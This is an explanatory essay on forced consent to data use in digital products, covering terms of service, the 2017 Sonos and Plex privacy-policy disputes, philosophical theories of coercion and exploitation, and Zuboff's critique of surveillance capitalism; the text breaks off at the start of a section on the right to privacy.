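# Forced consent to data use in digital products and Zuboff's critique of surveillance capitalism

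## What does it mean to make data use a condition of a product?

Most digital products come with a policy on how the maker may use data about its users, and many work only for people who accept it. Someone who wants a messaging app or smart speaker without the data policy usually can't find one. Forced consent is agreement to data use that a company obtains by making a product, or one of its functions, unavailable to people who refuse. The term describes how the company gets the agreement. Whether the agreement is valid is a separate question, with its own legal and ethical tests.

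Making data use a condition of a product is central to a dispute over how internet companies earn their money. Shoshana Zuboff, author of *The Age of Surveillance Capitalism* (2019), argues that companies take data about people's behaviour without any real exchange. Defenders of the business look at the same terms and consent buttons and see an ordinary exchange, in which people get services they value, often for no money, and are free to refuse.

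### Terms, notices and standard contracts

A digital service usually comes with two documents. One, the terms of service, is a contract about using it. The lawyer Kyle Mitchell writes in *Let's Not All Read Terms of Service* that these terms usually make users responsible for what they post and require any lawsuit to be filed in one named place. Some terms go further and let the company use people's photographs in advertising, or require disputes to go to private arbitration instead of a public court.

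A privacy policy is a public notice describing what data a company collects and what it does with them. *User Privacy and Large Language Models* (King, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) traces US privacy policies to the powers of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the country's consumer protection agency, which can require companies to publish their data practices and then keep to them. A notice alone does not require the reader to agree to anything. It becomes an agreement when the company adds a button for accepting it, or a sentence saying that using the product counts as agreement. The *Privacy Statement* (2017) of Sonos, which makes internet-connected speakers, has such a sentence near the top.

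The resulting system is called notice and consent. The company publishes its practices for users to read and treats those who continue as having agreed. King and colleagues point out that this leaves consumers to investigate the practices themselves. Users who do so can then take the offer or leave it. Rosch, then an FTC commissioner, wrote in *Dissenting Statement of Commissioner J. Thomas Rosch* (2012) that consumers had traditionally had no other choice about data collection. He was not a campaigner against such offers, and in the same statement he doubted that banning them would be constitutional.

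Lawyers have long used the term "contract of adhesion" for a standard contract that one side writes and the other can only accept or reject whole. A printed form whose clauses two firms negotiate doesn't qualify, because a contract of adhesion leaves no meaningful room for negotiation. Zuboff uses the term as a reproach. Mitchell accepts the description, though he wrote his essay because her passage on the subject annoyed him. He writes that people must be able to leave the deal for it to bind them, but that "they aren't entitled to take the service and leave the terms".

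### Data the service needs, and other uses

A map application needs the phone's location to give directions, but it does not need to pass that location to an advertiser, sell it to a data broker or use it to train an AI model. Because the same data can be put to both necessary and unnecessary uses, a list of what a company collects does not show what its product needs. Similarly, a chatbot must process a message to answer it, but training later models on that message is a further use. All six large American developers in the study by King and colleagues appeared to use messages this way by default.

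Bundling means asking for one agreement to cover both the data use needed to provide a service and data use for other purposes, such as advertising. A person who wants directions agrees to the advertising use with the same tap, and the company cannot tell afterwards which of the two the person wanted.

Some uses fall in between. Error reports, for example, help a company both repair the product that sent them and design the next one. In *Regulation through “bricking”*, a study of how makers control connected devices after the sale, Tusikov (2019) adds that companies collect some data before anyone knows what it will be useful for. Users cannot specifically agree to a use that the company has not thought of yet.

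### The forms the condition takes

In the strictest form, the app does not open or the device does not start unless the person agrees to the data use. In a milder form, the product works without agreement but some of its functions do not. For example, a television may play broadcasts but not show its streaming menu if the owner declines the policy. The harm depends on the function, and losing the main feature someone bought the product for is almost as bad as losing the whole product.

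A company can also charge people who refuse. Under consent-or-pay, which Meta has offered its users in Europe, people either accept personalised advertising, which is chosen using data about their behaviour, or pay a fee. Both groups get the full service, but the condition puts the most pressure on people with little money.

The mildest form is a default that stays on until someone changes it. This is an opt-out system, which treats people who never find the setting as if they had agreed, whereas an opt-in system uses data only if the person says yes. A default with a free and working off switch is not forced consent in the strict sense, because people can refuse and still keep the product. It belongs on the list because removing the switch is a small change that would turn it into the strongest form, in which people can refuse only by going without the product.

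### Changing the policy after the sale

A shopper who dislikes a product's data policy can leave it on the shelf and keep their money. An owner who gets a new policy two years later is in a worse position, because they have already spent the money, may have given away the device it replaced, and would lose something they already have if they refused.

Companies can make data use a condition of a product because many devices stay connected to them after they are sold. Hoofnagle, Kesari and Perzanowski call these products "tethered" in *The Tethered Economy*. According to Tusikov, owners who receive new terms can agree, stop using the product or, in some cases, keep using it with fewer functions. Continuing to use the product without responding to the terms may also count as agreement. Nest, a maker of smart-home devices, told customers that they accepted a product's licence by continuing to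 use it, and that they could stop using it if they did not want automatic updates.

The link also benefits owners by bringing security fixes to people who would never install them by hand. As Hurricane Irma approached Florida in 2017, Tusikov recounts, Tesla used it to give cars there more battery capacity for the evacuation, free for several weeks. But in 2016, Nest used the same kind of control to end the service behind a home hub called Revolv, which left working devices useless, though Nest offered refunds. As companies build these products now, owners cannot get the fixes without giving the maker this power.

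### The company's case

A website can admit one more visitor at almost no cost, but negotiating with each of them costs money. Mitchell observes that it would turn every new account into something like a corporate software sale. *Contract Law and the Control of Standardised Terms in Consumer Contracts* (1995) reports "remarkable agreement" among legal academics that standard forms are a good thing, most obviously because they remove the need to bargain. Firms can pass some of the saving on to customers as lower prices. Rakoff (1995) argues in *Contracts of Adhesion* that standard forms also partly serve the internal needs of a large organisation with many ranks and separate departments.

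All of this supports using the same terms for everyone, but it is a weaker argument for any particular term. A uniform policy can give every user the same on/off setting for data use, and software can store millions of people's choices without individual negotiation.

Companies cannot make some data collection optional, because they could not provide the service without the data. A streaming company whose catalogue differs by country has to know which country the listener is in, and a company that sends out security fixes has to know which version of the software each device runs.

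Many free services get their income from advertising. The FTC's *Trade Regulation Rule on Commercial Surveillance and Data Security* (2022), a call for public comment on possible new rules, sharply criticizes the trade in consumer data but acknowledges that this trade gives companies a reason to offer many of the services people have come to rely on. If everyone could refuse the advertising use and keep the service, the company would still pay to serve those who refused but would earn less from them, though how much less has to be measured. The FTC also notes that as these services become essential to daily life, consumers "may have little choice but to accept the terms".

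### Sonos in August 2017

Sonos sells speakers that play music from streaming services over a home network. In August 2017 it announced a new privacy statement in a blog post, which Computing's *Sonos to impose data sharing on users* quoted at length. The company said it would ask owners to acknowledge the statement when it updated their software in the coming days. It made the change partly because it was preparing to let people control their speakers through voice assistants such as Amazon's Alexa.

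Sonos divided the data from its speakers into groups and attached a different condition to each.

| Data | Examples | What an owner could do |
|---|---|---|
| Functional data: registration | Email address, location, serial number, IP address, login | Nothing; products worked only after registration |
| Functional data: system | Software version, audio settings, room names, error information | Nothing; Sonos offered no opt-out |
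| Additional usage data | Length of use, connected music services, plays, pauses and skips | Untick a box in the app; sharing was on by default |
| Audio data for voice control | Spoken commands after the wake word, noise levels in the room | Leave voice control off |

Sonos called the functional data "absolutely necessary" for the system to perform its basic functions securely. That is easy to believe of the software version but harder to believe of the postcode, which Sonos asked for at registration. A Sonos employee explained on the company's customer forum that the postcode let a radio service show nearby stations, a convenience some owners would never use. Sonos also gave "product improvement" as a reason for collecting functional data, and it sent promotional messages to the email address from registration, although owners could stop those. The postcode supports, in a small way, the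 complaint in Techdirt's *Sonos Users Forced To Choose Between Privacy And Working Hardware* that companies tend to count too much data as essential.

The optional data were also less optional than the table suggests. Voice control worked only if the owner let Sonos collect the additional usage data along with the audio. If an owner asked Sonos to delete all personal data, the speakers would stop working. Within one product, Sonos therefore applied the strictest form of the condition to registration, withheld voice control from owners who refused the data collection it required, and collected usage data by default.

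Sonos gave two answers about what would happen to owners who declined the new privacy statement. A spokesperson told ZDNet that these owners could not update their software and that their product would lose functions over time. Techdirt quoted the spokesperson as adding that owners could either acknowledge the policy or accept that "over time their product may cease to function". *Sonos Holds Software Updates Hostage If You Don’t Sign New Privacy Agreement* (Consumerist, 2017) noted that Sonos did not specify which functions would go. The answer on the forum was softer. In *Privacy statement concern*, jimdery (2017), who owned seven Sonos products, asked whether the company would disable the products of people who withheld information, and the employee replied: "No, Sonos will not disable your products."

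Both answers can be true. On this account, Sonos had no plan to switch anything off. But a speaker without updates probably becomes incompatible over time with the music services and phone apps it depends on, and it misses security fixes in the meantime. For the owner, the result may be much the same as if Sonos had switched the speaker off, though it would happen more slowly and it would be harder to say when.

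The accounts also differ on how much the policy had changed. Privacy International's *Sonos requires customers to accept new data demands with no opt-out* describes a policy that let the company begin collecting audio settings and errors. The employee on the forum said the new statement was the same as the old one except for the usage data, which were optional. Sonos said publicly that earlier versions had already covered its sharing with partners and that the new one was more specific. It added that the data improved the listening experience and helped keep the software secure, and that the company did not keep recordings of voice commands or sell personal data.

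The update screen bundled all of this together. Another owner in the *Privacy statement concern* thread, who had already opted out of usage data, reported that the screen's only option was to agree to the policy. A fellow customer answered that agreeing did not waive the right to opt out, because the policy itself promised it. That is a fair point, and it narrows the complaint considerably. Owners could still refuse the usage data afterwards in the settings, but they had to accept the rest to receive updates.

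Sonos customers had paid for their hardware, so the need for advertising income is the weakest of the usual defences for the company. Joe Jerome, a policy analyst at the Center for Democracy & Technology, a digital rights group, objected mainly on the grounds that people had bought the product. He expected more companies to tie the core services of purchased products to ever-changing policies, and he thought this unfair unless basic functions kept working for people who refused. Under Sonos' 2017 statement, continued use after any revision counted as acceptance. In 2024 the company removed its broad promise not to sell data, saying that more detailed information would meet regulatory standards, and told people who did not want their data shared for advertising to opt out by email. A later edition of Sonos' *Privacy Statement* still separates functional data from additional usage data.

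Plex, which makes software for organising films and music, tried something similar in the same week of August 2017. It announced a policy that gave users no way to opt out of data collection, even those who had paid for lifetime access. Many users complained on its forum, and Techdirt reports that the company reversed the decision within days. Plex could evidently run its software without the condition, which suggests that the condition was a business decision.

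## When does clicking "I agree" count as consent?

Consent can make an otherwise wrong act permissible. Surgery, for example, would be assault without the patient's permission. Privacy law relies on consent in much the same way. Solove (2024), in *Murky Consent*, uses the legal scholar Heidi Hurd's phrase "moral magic" to describe how agreement turns illegal or immoral uses of data into legitimate ones. Companies expect a click on "I agree" to have this effect, so it matters whether the click meets the conditions people set for consent elsewhere.

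### The usual conditions

Medicine has the most developed account of these conditions. Writers on medical consent usually list five elements: the patient is competent to decide, has received the relevant information, understands it, acts voluntarily and agrees. Faden and Beauchamp (1986), in *The Concepts of Informed Consent and Competence*, accept the list as a summary of what institutions require but not as a definition of consent. In their view, a person consents by intentionally authorising someone to do something, with substantial understanding and largely free of control by others. Authorising something takes more than going along with it. A child who submits to a spanking from the school principal does not authorise it, and Faden and Beauchamp think patients often submit to doctors in the same way.

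They distinguish consent that authorises something from consent that merely satisfies an institution's rules. In their example, a nineteen-year-old thinks carefully and agrees to give a kidney to her injured twin, in a state where people cannot consent to surgery until they are twenty-one. She has authorised the operation, but the hospital has no legally effective consent. The reverse happens when a hospital collects a signature from a patient who does not understand the form, which staff sometimes call "consenting the patient". A click on "I agree" satisfies the rules wherever the law accepts clicks, but it does not show that the user authorised anything.

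Rules about consent tend to focus on disclosure because an institution can easily check whether someone gave the information. In a 1982 survey of American physicians, discussed in Beauchamp and Faden's *Informed Consent*, only 26 percent connected informed consent with the patient giving permission or agreeing. Most seemed to think it meant explaining the condition and the treatment. Notice and consent has a similar weakness, since a company can publish a complete policy that no one has understood or approved.

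According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informed Consent*, some philosophers think researchers have done their part once they give people a fair opportunity to understand what they are agreeing to, even if some don't take it. By the same reasoning, someone who never opened a privacy policy can still have consented to it. But the opportunity has to be real, and the same article points out that a form listing every serious risk can become so long that it prevents understanding. A privacy policy can have the same problem.

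Forced consent mainly raises the question of whether a person agreed voluntarily. A competent person can read and fully understand a policy and still have no acceptable way to refuse it.

### Threats, offers and baselines

Philosophers generally agree that coercion makes consent invalid, but they disagree about what coercion is. The modern debate starts from Robert Nozick's 1969 essay. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coercion* gives a simplified version of his conditions. One person coerces another if the first credibly announces a consequence that would make some action less attractive, and the second refrains from the action at least partly to avoid that consequence.

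A robber who demands a wallet and a travel agent who demands payment for a holiday both attach an unwelcome consequence to refusing, as ordinary offers do. To tell threats from offers, philosophers compare what happens after a refusal with a baseline, the situation the person would normally be in without the proposal. If refusing leaves the person worse off than the baseline, the proposal is a threat, and otherwise it is an offer. The robber is making a threat because people don't normally get hurt for keeping their wallets, and the travel agent is making an offer because people don't normally get a holiday without paying.

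Nozick described the baseline as the normal or expected course of events, but "expected" can mean either what will probably happen or what ought to happen. Kiener, in *Coercion*, calls these the statistical baseline and the moral baseline. They give different results in Nozick's example of a slave owner who beats a slave every day and proposes to skip tomorrow's beating if the slave does what he asks. The proposal is an offer compared with what usually happens, but a threat compared with what the slave is entitled to. When the two baselines differ, Nozick uses the one the recipient prefers.

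Michael Gorr went further and let the recipient's preferences set the baseline in every case. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains why this is a problem. Customers would prefer free electricity, so on Gorr's view a utility that cuts off people who don't pay would be coercing them. Users of free digital services would also prefer to have them without the data policy, but that preference alone cannot make the policy a threat.

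Moral accounts of coercion usually start from Alan Wertheimer's work, which relies on what people are entitled to. In *Legal and Extra-Legal Voluntariness*, Wertheimer (1983) argues that an agreement is involuntary only if the pressure is strong enough to compel the person and it is wrong for the other side to compel them. Suppose a patient sues a doctor for $1,000,000, and the doctor offers $200,000 while threatening a long trial. The patient may feel forced to accept, but the agreement is voluntary because the doctor has a right to go to trial.

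A wrongful threat does not by itself invalidate consent. Wertheimer cites *Kaplan v. Kaplan*, in which a husband signed over property after his wife threatened to publicise his affairs. The court was willing to assume that her threat was wrongful, but did not accept that the prospect of embarrassment had left him unable to make a contract.

The choice of baseline matters a great deal for products that people have already bought. Suppose a company tells the owners of working speakers that the speakers will lose functions unless they accept a new data policy. Owners who refuse end up worse off than if the company had kept supporting the speakers as before, so this is a threat on the statistical baseline. On the moral baseline, whether it is a threat depends on what the owners paid for. If the price included years of software updates, the company is threatening to withhold something it owes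 them. If the price covered only the speaker as sold, updates are an extra benefit, and the company has a better claim to attach conditions to them.

A company could compare itself to a merchant who raises his prices, an example from the philosopher Harry Frankfurt that appears in the course handout *Coercion* (2026). The merchant leaves his customers worse off than before, but he is only making a poorer offer. The comparison is weak because the speaker's owner has already paid, unlike the merchant's customers.

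Under Wertheimer's approach, critics of forced consent can't show that a data policy is unfair by calling it coercive, because they must first show that users were entitled to something better. In *Coercive Wage Offers*, Zimmerman opposes accounts that put this moral question first. He argues that people object to coercion because it undermines freedom, so it should be possible to identify the loss of freedom before deciding who has which rights.

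Zimmerman asks instead what the person would have if the other side were not actively blocking better options. He imagines an employer offering very low wages to a destitute person on an island. Zimmerman considers the offer coercive if the employer has been preventing anyone from building boats to leave, but not if the employer found the person in that condition, though it may then still be exploitative. By the same test, a large social network helped create its members' lack of alternatives if it stopped them from taking their contacts to a rival, but not if people simply preferred it.

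Joan McGregor thinks the origin of the imbalance does not matter. On her account, a stronger party coerces a weaker one by taking advantage of the weaker party's dependence on it and its own influence over whether the weaker party suffers serious harm, such as loss of life, health or security. Few apps control anything so important, although a person who finds work through a platform may depend on it for income.

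### Having enough options

People can also lack a real choice when nobody has threatened them. Joseph Raz argued in *The Morality of Freedom* that an autonomous life requires an adequate range of options as well as freedom from coercion and manipulation. In one of his examples, a man trapped in a pit can decide only trivial things, such as when to sleep. In another, a wild animal hunts a woman on an island, so every decision she makes is about survival. Both people make choices all day without having much control over the course of their lives.

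Raz was writing about whole lives, and a person who has to do without one app still has far more options than the man in his pit example. His requirement is hard to apply to a single product, but it is more useful for judging a whole market. If every television on sale reported what its owner watched, buyers could still choose the brand and screen size, but not a television that kept their viewing private.

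Raz also thought that autonomy is valuable only when used to pursue good things, so bad options add nothing to its value. If so, banning a harmful data deal would not deprive users of any valuable autonomy. *Revisiting Raz on Autonomy* finds Raz's claim too strong, and Wall, in *Autonomy and Options*, argues that some people may need bad options to have an adequate range of options. Wall also sees no plausible case for providing everyone with an adequate range. Someone who lacks a good alternative therefore does not automatically have a claim against the company whose product they want.

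A lack of alternatives does not always invalidate consent either. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a rich patient who will die unless she takes a drug with very unpleasant side effects. She has no decent alternative, but it would be absurd to refuse her the drug on the grounds that her consent is involuntary. One response is that consent is invalid only when the offer itself unfairly takes options away, as the robber's does.

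But alternatives seem to make some difference. The same article considers poor patients who can get a life-saving drug only by joining a risky trial. If the researchers provide the drug whether or not the patients join, the patients can decide about the trial more freely. Similarly, people who let a company use their data for advertising give better consent if they could have refused and kept the service.

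### Agreements that are voluntary but unfair

Exploitation, unlike coercion, can benefit both sides. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on exploitation distinguishes harmful from mutually beneficial exploitation, and adds that exploitation can also be structural, when the rules of a system unfairly favour one group. In a typical mutually beneficial case, an employer with little competition for workers pays them a small part of the value they produce. The workers prefer the job to unemployment, but the employer keeps most of the benefit. Zuboff denies that users and companies are trading at all, but people who do see a trade can still object to how it divides the gains. To support that objection, they would need to know roughly how much the data earn and how much the service costs to run.

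The usual reply to such complaints is known as the nonworseness problem. Suppose a company has no duty to run a messaging service but offers one on condition that users accept personalised advertising, and people who understand the condition choose to accept it. It is hard to see how the company wrongs them, since they prefer this to having no service and the company was free to offer none. *Exploitation's Grounding Problem* concludes that many standard examples of exploitation involve valid consent and are not wrong.

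This is a good argument for data-funded services. Nobody is entitled to a free service on their own terms, as Mitchell argued about standard contracts, and a ban takes away an option that people have chosen. If a fee replaces the advertising, people with little money may lose the most. Solove (2013) thinks that consent to data use often means little, but he writes in *Privacy Self-Management and the Consent Dilemma* that paternalistic rules deny people the freedom to choose even more directly than poor consent does.

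However, the argument assumes that the only alternative to the company's terms is no service. A company that could not insist on personalised advertising might charge a fee, show advertising that does not depend on behaviour, or accept a lower profit. The argument also considers only the two parties to the agreement, although someone who uploads an address book shares other people's phone numbers. It is also weaker for the speaker, because its owner isn't asking for a free service.

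A legislature can also ban an agreement that people make voluntarily. Wertheimer makes this point about plea bargaining, in which defendants plead guilty in return for a lighter sentence. Their pleas may be voluntary, but the practice might still be worth abolishing if it weakened deterrence or produced punishments unrelated to what people deserve. Lawmakers can likewise give reasons for restricting the trade in data that don't depend on whether users consented.

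### Consent to data use in particular

Most of these theories consider one agreement between two parties, but data use involves a very large number of agreements. In a 2013 article on why this matters, Solove describes "privacy self-management", a system that leaves people to protect their own privacy by accepting or refusing each use of their data. Part of the problem is that people reason badly about such decisions, but Solove thinks that even careful and well-informed people would fail, because they deal with too many companies and the harm often comes from combining data that different companies collected at different times. Someone may reasonably agree to share their shopping history with one company and their location with another, without being able to judge what a third company could learn from both. He concludes that the privacy harms and benefits of all these agreements have to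 be assessed together, which a person deciding about one policy cannot do.

*The Pathologies of Digital Consent* (Richards and Hartzog, 2019) identifies three ways individual agreements go wrong. Consent is unwitting when people don't understand what they are agreeing to, coerced when they would lose too much by refusing, and incapacitated when they cannot consent at all, as with young children. Richards and Hartzog expect consent to work best when people make the choice rarely, can easily imagine the harm and have a reason to take the decision seriously. Agreeing to surgery fits that description well, but accepting the fifth privacy policy of the week does not, because the decision is routine and any harm is remote and hard to picture.

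In *Consentability* (2019), law professor Nancy Kim asks when the state should stop people from consenting to something. She discusses how cognitive biases affect consent, especially when time passes between agreeing to an act and the act itself. People often regret such decisions. Data policies involve this delay, since a company may use information years after the user agreed. Kim thinks the purpose of consent is to protect and promote autonomy, so she judges whether the state may forbid a choice by its effect on autonomy. Her harder examples include assisted suicide and consumer travel to Mars, and most data policies look minor beside them. If Solove is right about accumulation, though, many minor agreements could still add up to something serious.

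These writers broadly agree that consent to data use works badly, but they disagree about whether to try to fix it. In *Murky Consent*, Solove argues that consent is mostly a fiction and that the law should treat it as one. Agreement would give a company only a weak licence to use data, subject to legal limits that include duties to the user. In *Defending Consent in Privacy Law*, Frischmann and Rajtmajer agree that current mechanisms don't obtain actual consent, but they criticise other scholars for giving up before seriously considering how to improve them. In *Protecting Consumers in a Post-Consent World*, Lemley reports that privacy scholars are abandoning notice and consent "in droves".

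The disagreement affects what can be done about forced consent. Letting people refuse without losing the product is an obvious first step if consent is worth repairing. But if Solove is right, that would help less than its supporters hope, because people would still be making thousands of decisions they could not properly assess.

### Three cases

The theories give different results for different products. In the first case below, a speaker loses functions unless its owner, who has already paid for it, accepts a new data policy. In the second, a social network that most of a person's friends use requires members to accept personalised advertising. In the third, a chatbot company requires users to let it train models on their conversations, but several rivals offer similar chatbots.

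| Question | Speaker | Social network | Chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does refusing leave people worse off than they would have been? | Yes | Existing members, yes; newcomers, no | Existing users, slightly; newcomers, no |
| Does it leave them worse off than they are entitled to be? | Yes, if the price included continued support | Probably not, unless they have a right to access | Probably not |
| Do they have a good alternative? | Only at the cost of another speaker | Few, because their friends use this one | Several, if the rivals' data terms differ |
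| Did the company limit their alternatives? | Yes, if only it can supply updates | Only if it obstructed rivals or stopped people leaving | No |
| Could the deal be unfair even if voluntary? | Yes; owners give more for what they already had | Yes, if the company keeps most of the gains | Less likely, since rivals compete for users |

The speaker does badly on almost every test, even though its maker may have a small share of the market. The company can still dispute what the price included, or argue that losing some of a speaker's functions is too small a harm to invalidate an agreement. Kiener makes a similar point about a threat to break someone's windows unless they consent to something. The threat is wrongful, but it may not be serious enough to invalidate the consent, partly because the victim could demand compensation for the windows. On this view, the owner has a good claim to a refund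 or a repair, but a less certain claim that the agreement was never valid.

The theories disagree most about the social network. If an existing member and a newcomer receive the same terms on the same day, the statistical baseline treats them as a threat to the member and an offer to the newcomer. Wertheimer's approach treats both proposals as offers if nobody is entitled to membership. Zimmerman's answer depends on how the company became dominant. McGregor's depends on how exclusion would affect the particular person, so a shopkeeper who gets most orders through the network has a stronger complaint than someone who uses it to look at holiday photographs.

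The chatbot raises the fewest concerns about pressure, because a person who dislikes the terms can use another one, provided that rivals offer different terms. Someone who compared only the default settings of the six developers that King and colleagues studied would apparently have found no difference on this point. Understanding is also a problem, however many rivals there are. A user accepts the policy before the first conversation and may mention an illness or a failing marriage months later, so when the user clicks "I agree", neither the user nor the company knows what information the agreement will cover.

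## What is Zuboff's argument about behavioural data?

Theories of coercion and exploitation are used to judge whether a deal was forced or unfair. Zuboff, a professor emerita at Harvard Business School, argues that users and internet companies have no deal to judge, because the companies do their real business with someone else.

Zuboff calls this surveillance capitalism, an economic order that turns human experience into data and uses it to predict and change behaviour for profit. John Bellamy Foster and Robert McChesney had already used the phrase in the title of a 2014 article in the socialist magazine *Monthly Review*. Their article dealt with military and state surveillance as well as advertising. In *Big other*, Zuboff (2015) applied the phrase to a commercial system that she thought Google had pioneered, and most people now use it in her sense.

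Zuboff came to the subject by studying what happened when companies brought computers into the workplace in the 1980s. She noticed that the computers running a process also recorded it, along with workers' keystrokes and bathroom breaks. Managers and workers then had to settle who could learn from the records. In her later work, she extends this question to the rest of life, asking who knows, who decides who knows, and who decides who decides.

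### The argument in four steps

Zuboff has restated her argument several times since 2015, with some changes of vocabulary. Its main steps are these:

1. A company claims people's experience as free raw material and records it as data about their behaviour.
2. The company uses some of the data to run and improve its service. It keeps the rest, which Zuboff calls behavioural surplus.
3. Computers analyse the surplus to predict what people will do.
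4. The company sells the predictions to businesses that want to know or influence what people will do, in what Zuboff calls "human futures markets".

Zuboff's 2020 book chapter *Caveat Usor* explains the opening step with an idea from the economic historian Karl Polanyi. Polanyi argued in 1944 that a market economy treats human life as labour, nature as land and exchange as money, so that people can buy and sell them. Zuboff thinks companies have now done the same with private experience. Before a company can collect data, it has to decide that what people do on a website or in their kitchen is there for it to record, and she denies that anyone gave it that right.

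Behavioural surplus includes much more than the information people knowingly hand over. Someone who posts a photograph has chosen to share the picture, but a company may also infer things about them from its colours or the exclamation marks in the caption. The person has probably never thought about these inferences, and sharing the picture does not mean agreeing to them.

Zuboff denies that users are trading with the company, because its sales are to other businesses. Advertisers are the customers, and users are only the source of the raw material. She contrasts this with Henry Ford, who saw that a maker of cheap cars needed workers and customers who could afford them. Zuboff points out that the three largest Detroit carmakers had revenues of $250 billion and employed 1.2 million people in 1990, while the top three Silicon Valley companies had almost as much revenue in 2014 with 137,000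 employees. She argues that a company that doesn't need the public as buyers or workers has little reason to treat it well, though such a company still needs its users to come back.

### Google from 2000 to 2004

Google is Zuboff's main example. The young company had logs of what people searched for, which it at first treated as waste and stored carelessly. It then found that it could use the logs to improve its search results. At this stage all the value in the data went back to users, and Zuboff does not object to that. But Google had not yet found a way to make much money.

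Advertisers on Google originally chose which search terms their advertisements would appear beside. When the dot-com bubble burst and investors threatened to abandon the company, Google's leaders decided to use its logs, which no other company had, to work out which advertisements a user was likely to click on. This let Google predict the click-through rate, the share of people who click on an advertisement after seeing it. In *Surveillance Capitalism or Democracy?*, Zuboff (2022) calls this prediction "the solid gold computation that saved the little company".

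Google also looked for data beyond its own logs. Zuboff quotes its 2003 patent application for a method of building user profiles, which could infer facts about people even if they had withheld those facts "because of privacy considerations". This is some of her best evidence that companies take data, since these users had in effect refused to give it. The application doesn't prove that Google used the method, but it shows that Google had considered people who wanted to withhold information and had planned a way to infer it anyway.

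Google kept this quiet. Douglas Edwards, a former Google executive, recalled that co-founder Larry Page opposed anything that might "stir the privacy pot and endanger our ability to gather data". Zuboff accepts that Google had ordinary commercial reasons to hide a profitable method from rivals. She thinks it also needed to hide the method from users and lawmakers, who might have stopped it.

The public learned how profitable the method was when Google listed its shares in 2004. Revenue had grown by 3,590 percent, an increase that Zuboff calls the "surveillance dividend". *Caveat Usor* gives the period of this growth as 2000 to 2004, but Zuboff later counts from 2001, which fits the revenue figures she has published elsewhere of $86 million in 2001 and $3.2 billion in 2004. The percentage covers all of Google's revenue and starts from a small base, so it cannot show how much of the growth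 came from behavioural surplus and how much from more searches and advertisers.

Facebook adopted the method after hiring Sheryl Sandberg, Google's head of online advertising, in 2008. Zuboff thinks it has since spread to companies that charge for their products. In 2018 Jim Hackett, then head of Ford, talked about earning money from data on the 100 million people who ride in Ford vehicles. He said Ford's lending business already had data on what its customers earned, where they worked and whether they were married. If Zuboff is right, people can't avoid surveillance capitalism just by paying for the products they use.

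### Scale, scope and action

Companies that sell predictions compete on accuracy. Zuboff argues that this competition creates three pressures, each of which leads companies further into people's lives.

Companies seek scale because machine learning generally works better with more data. They want to have as many users as possible and to record as much as possible of what each one does.

Zuboff uses "scope" to mean the variety of behavioural data a company collects. A company that has a person's search history can predict more about them if it also knows where they drive, what they watch and how they sound when they talk. Zuboff sees smartphones, connected cars and voice assistants partly as ways of collecting these other kinds of data. Companies also look for more intimate data, such as signs of emotion in a face or voice.

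Zuboff argues that companies are pushed to influence what people do because that is the surest way to predict it. In the game Pokémon Go, which began inside Google, players walked around real towns looking for virtual creatures. Businesses such as McDonald's and Starbucks paid the game's maker to bring players to their premises. Zuboff also cites two experiments, published in 2012 and 2014, in which Facebook changed what users saw to affect whether they voted and how they felt. A leaked Facebook document from 2017, written for advertisers in Australia and New Zealand, described how the company could tell when young people felt "stressed" or "useless". Facebook denied targeting people in this way, but a former product manager said the denial was a lie.

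These cases show that companies have tried to change people's behaviour and have charged other businesses for doing so. They are weaker evidence of how much behaviour changed, which is one of the main points Zuboff's critics dispute. A drugstore chain's chief data scientist told Zuboff that the technology could make people do things, even if it worked on only five percent of them.

### Big Other, instrumentarian power and epistemic inequality

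Zuboff has invented several terms for the power that she thinks results, including "Big Other", the network of devices, sensors and software that records what people do and can act on it. She chose the name as a contrast to Big Brother, the dictator in George Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four*, who stands for a single centre of command. Big Other instead consists of a very large number of connected products, from phones to toasters. Zuboff also contrasts it with the panopticon, Jeremy Bentham's design for a building in which one observer can watch everyone, because people could leave the panopticon and behave as they liked outside.

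Zuboff uses "instrumentarian power" to mean the ability to use this network to steer people's behaviour towards someone else's goals. It works through rewards, well-timed messages and the choices that appear on a screen. Totalitarian states used terror and demanded belief, but a company with instrumentarian power doesn't need violence, and it doesn't matter to the company what people believe as long as they click, buy or turn up.

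"Epistemic inequality" means unequal access to knowledge, especially the gap between what people can know and what others can know about them. Zuboff describes two texts. Users write and read the public text, which consists of their posts, searches, photographs and messages. Companies use it to compile a second text, the "shadow text", which only they can read. In 2016 Facebook said its systems made more than six million predictions per second. A member could read every post they had written on Facebook without seeing any of the predictions made from those posts.

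### The exchange with Hal Varian

Hal Varian, Google's chief economist, gave the opposite view in two articles from 2010 and 2014, which Zuboff quotes at length. Varian argues that people accept a loss of privacy in exchange for something they want, such as a mortgage, medical advice or help from a digital assistant. They already tell their doctors, lawyers and accountants a great deal, he says. He gives his own reason for sharing so much: "Because I get something in return".

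Varian also suggested predicting what everyone will want in future by looking at what rich people have now. Rich people have personal assistants, and Google was building a digital one, Google Now, that would offer information before its user asked. It would have to know a lot about people, but he expected it to be so useful that present worries would come to seem "quaint and old fashioned".

Zuboff rejects the comparison of Google with doctors and lawyers. Doctors depend on their patients' trust, have legal duties towards them and can lose the right to practise. She wrote in 2015 that Google had no comparable duties to its users and knew far more about them than they knew about it. Her reply would be much weaker wherever lawmakers gave companies similar duties.

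On Zuboff's account, the fact that billions of people keep using a service doesn't show that they approve of its terms. They accept the terms because the services have become necessary for ordinary social life and are hard to do without. Zuboff calls this a Faustian pact, after the legend of the scholar who sold his soul to the devil. She considers it illegitimate because nobody should have to choose between taking part in society and keeping their privacy. She thinks the conflict leads to "psychic numbing", in which people stop noticing the surveillance or tell themselves that they have nothing to hide.

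Zuboff's evidence that people depend on these services is thin. She cites a 2010 BBC poll in which 79 percent of people in 26 countries called internet access a fundamental right, but that result is about access to the internet, not to a particular company's services, such as Google's. She also mentions Americans who called the emergency services when Facebook went down for a few hours in 2014, which shows that some people were very attached to it. Psychic numbing is also hard to test, because someone content with the exchange would look much like someone numb to it.

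Zuboff and Varian disagree largely about which baseline to compare users against. Varian compares people who use the service with people who don't have it, and concludes that users gain. Zuboff compares users with people who could have the service without the surveillance, because she thinks users are entitled to that. Under Wertheimer's account of coercion, she has to defend this entitlement, and she does so partly through her view of privacy.

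### Who holds the right to privacy

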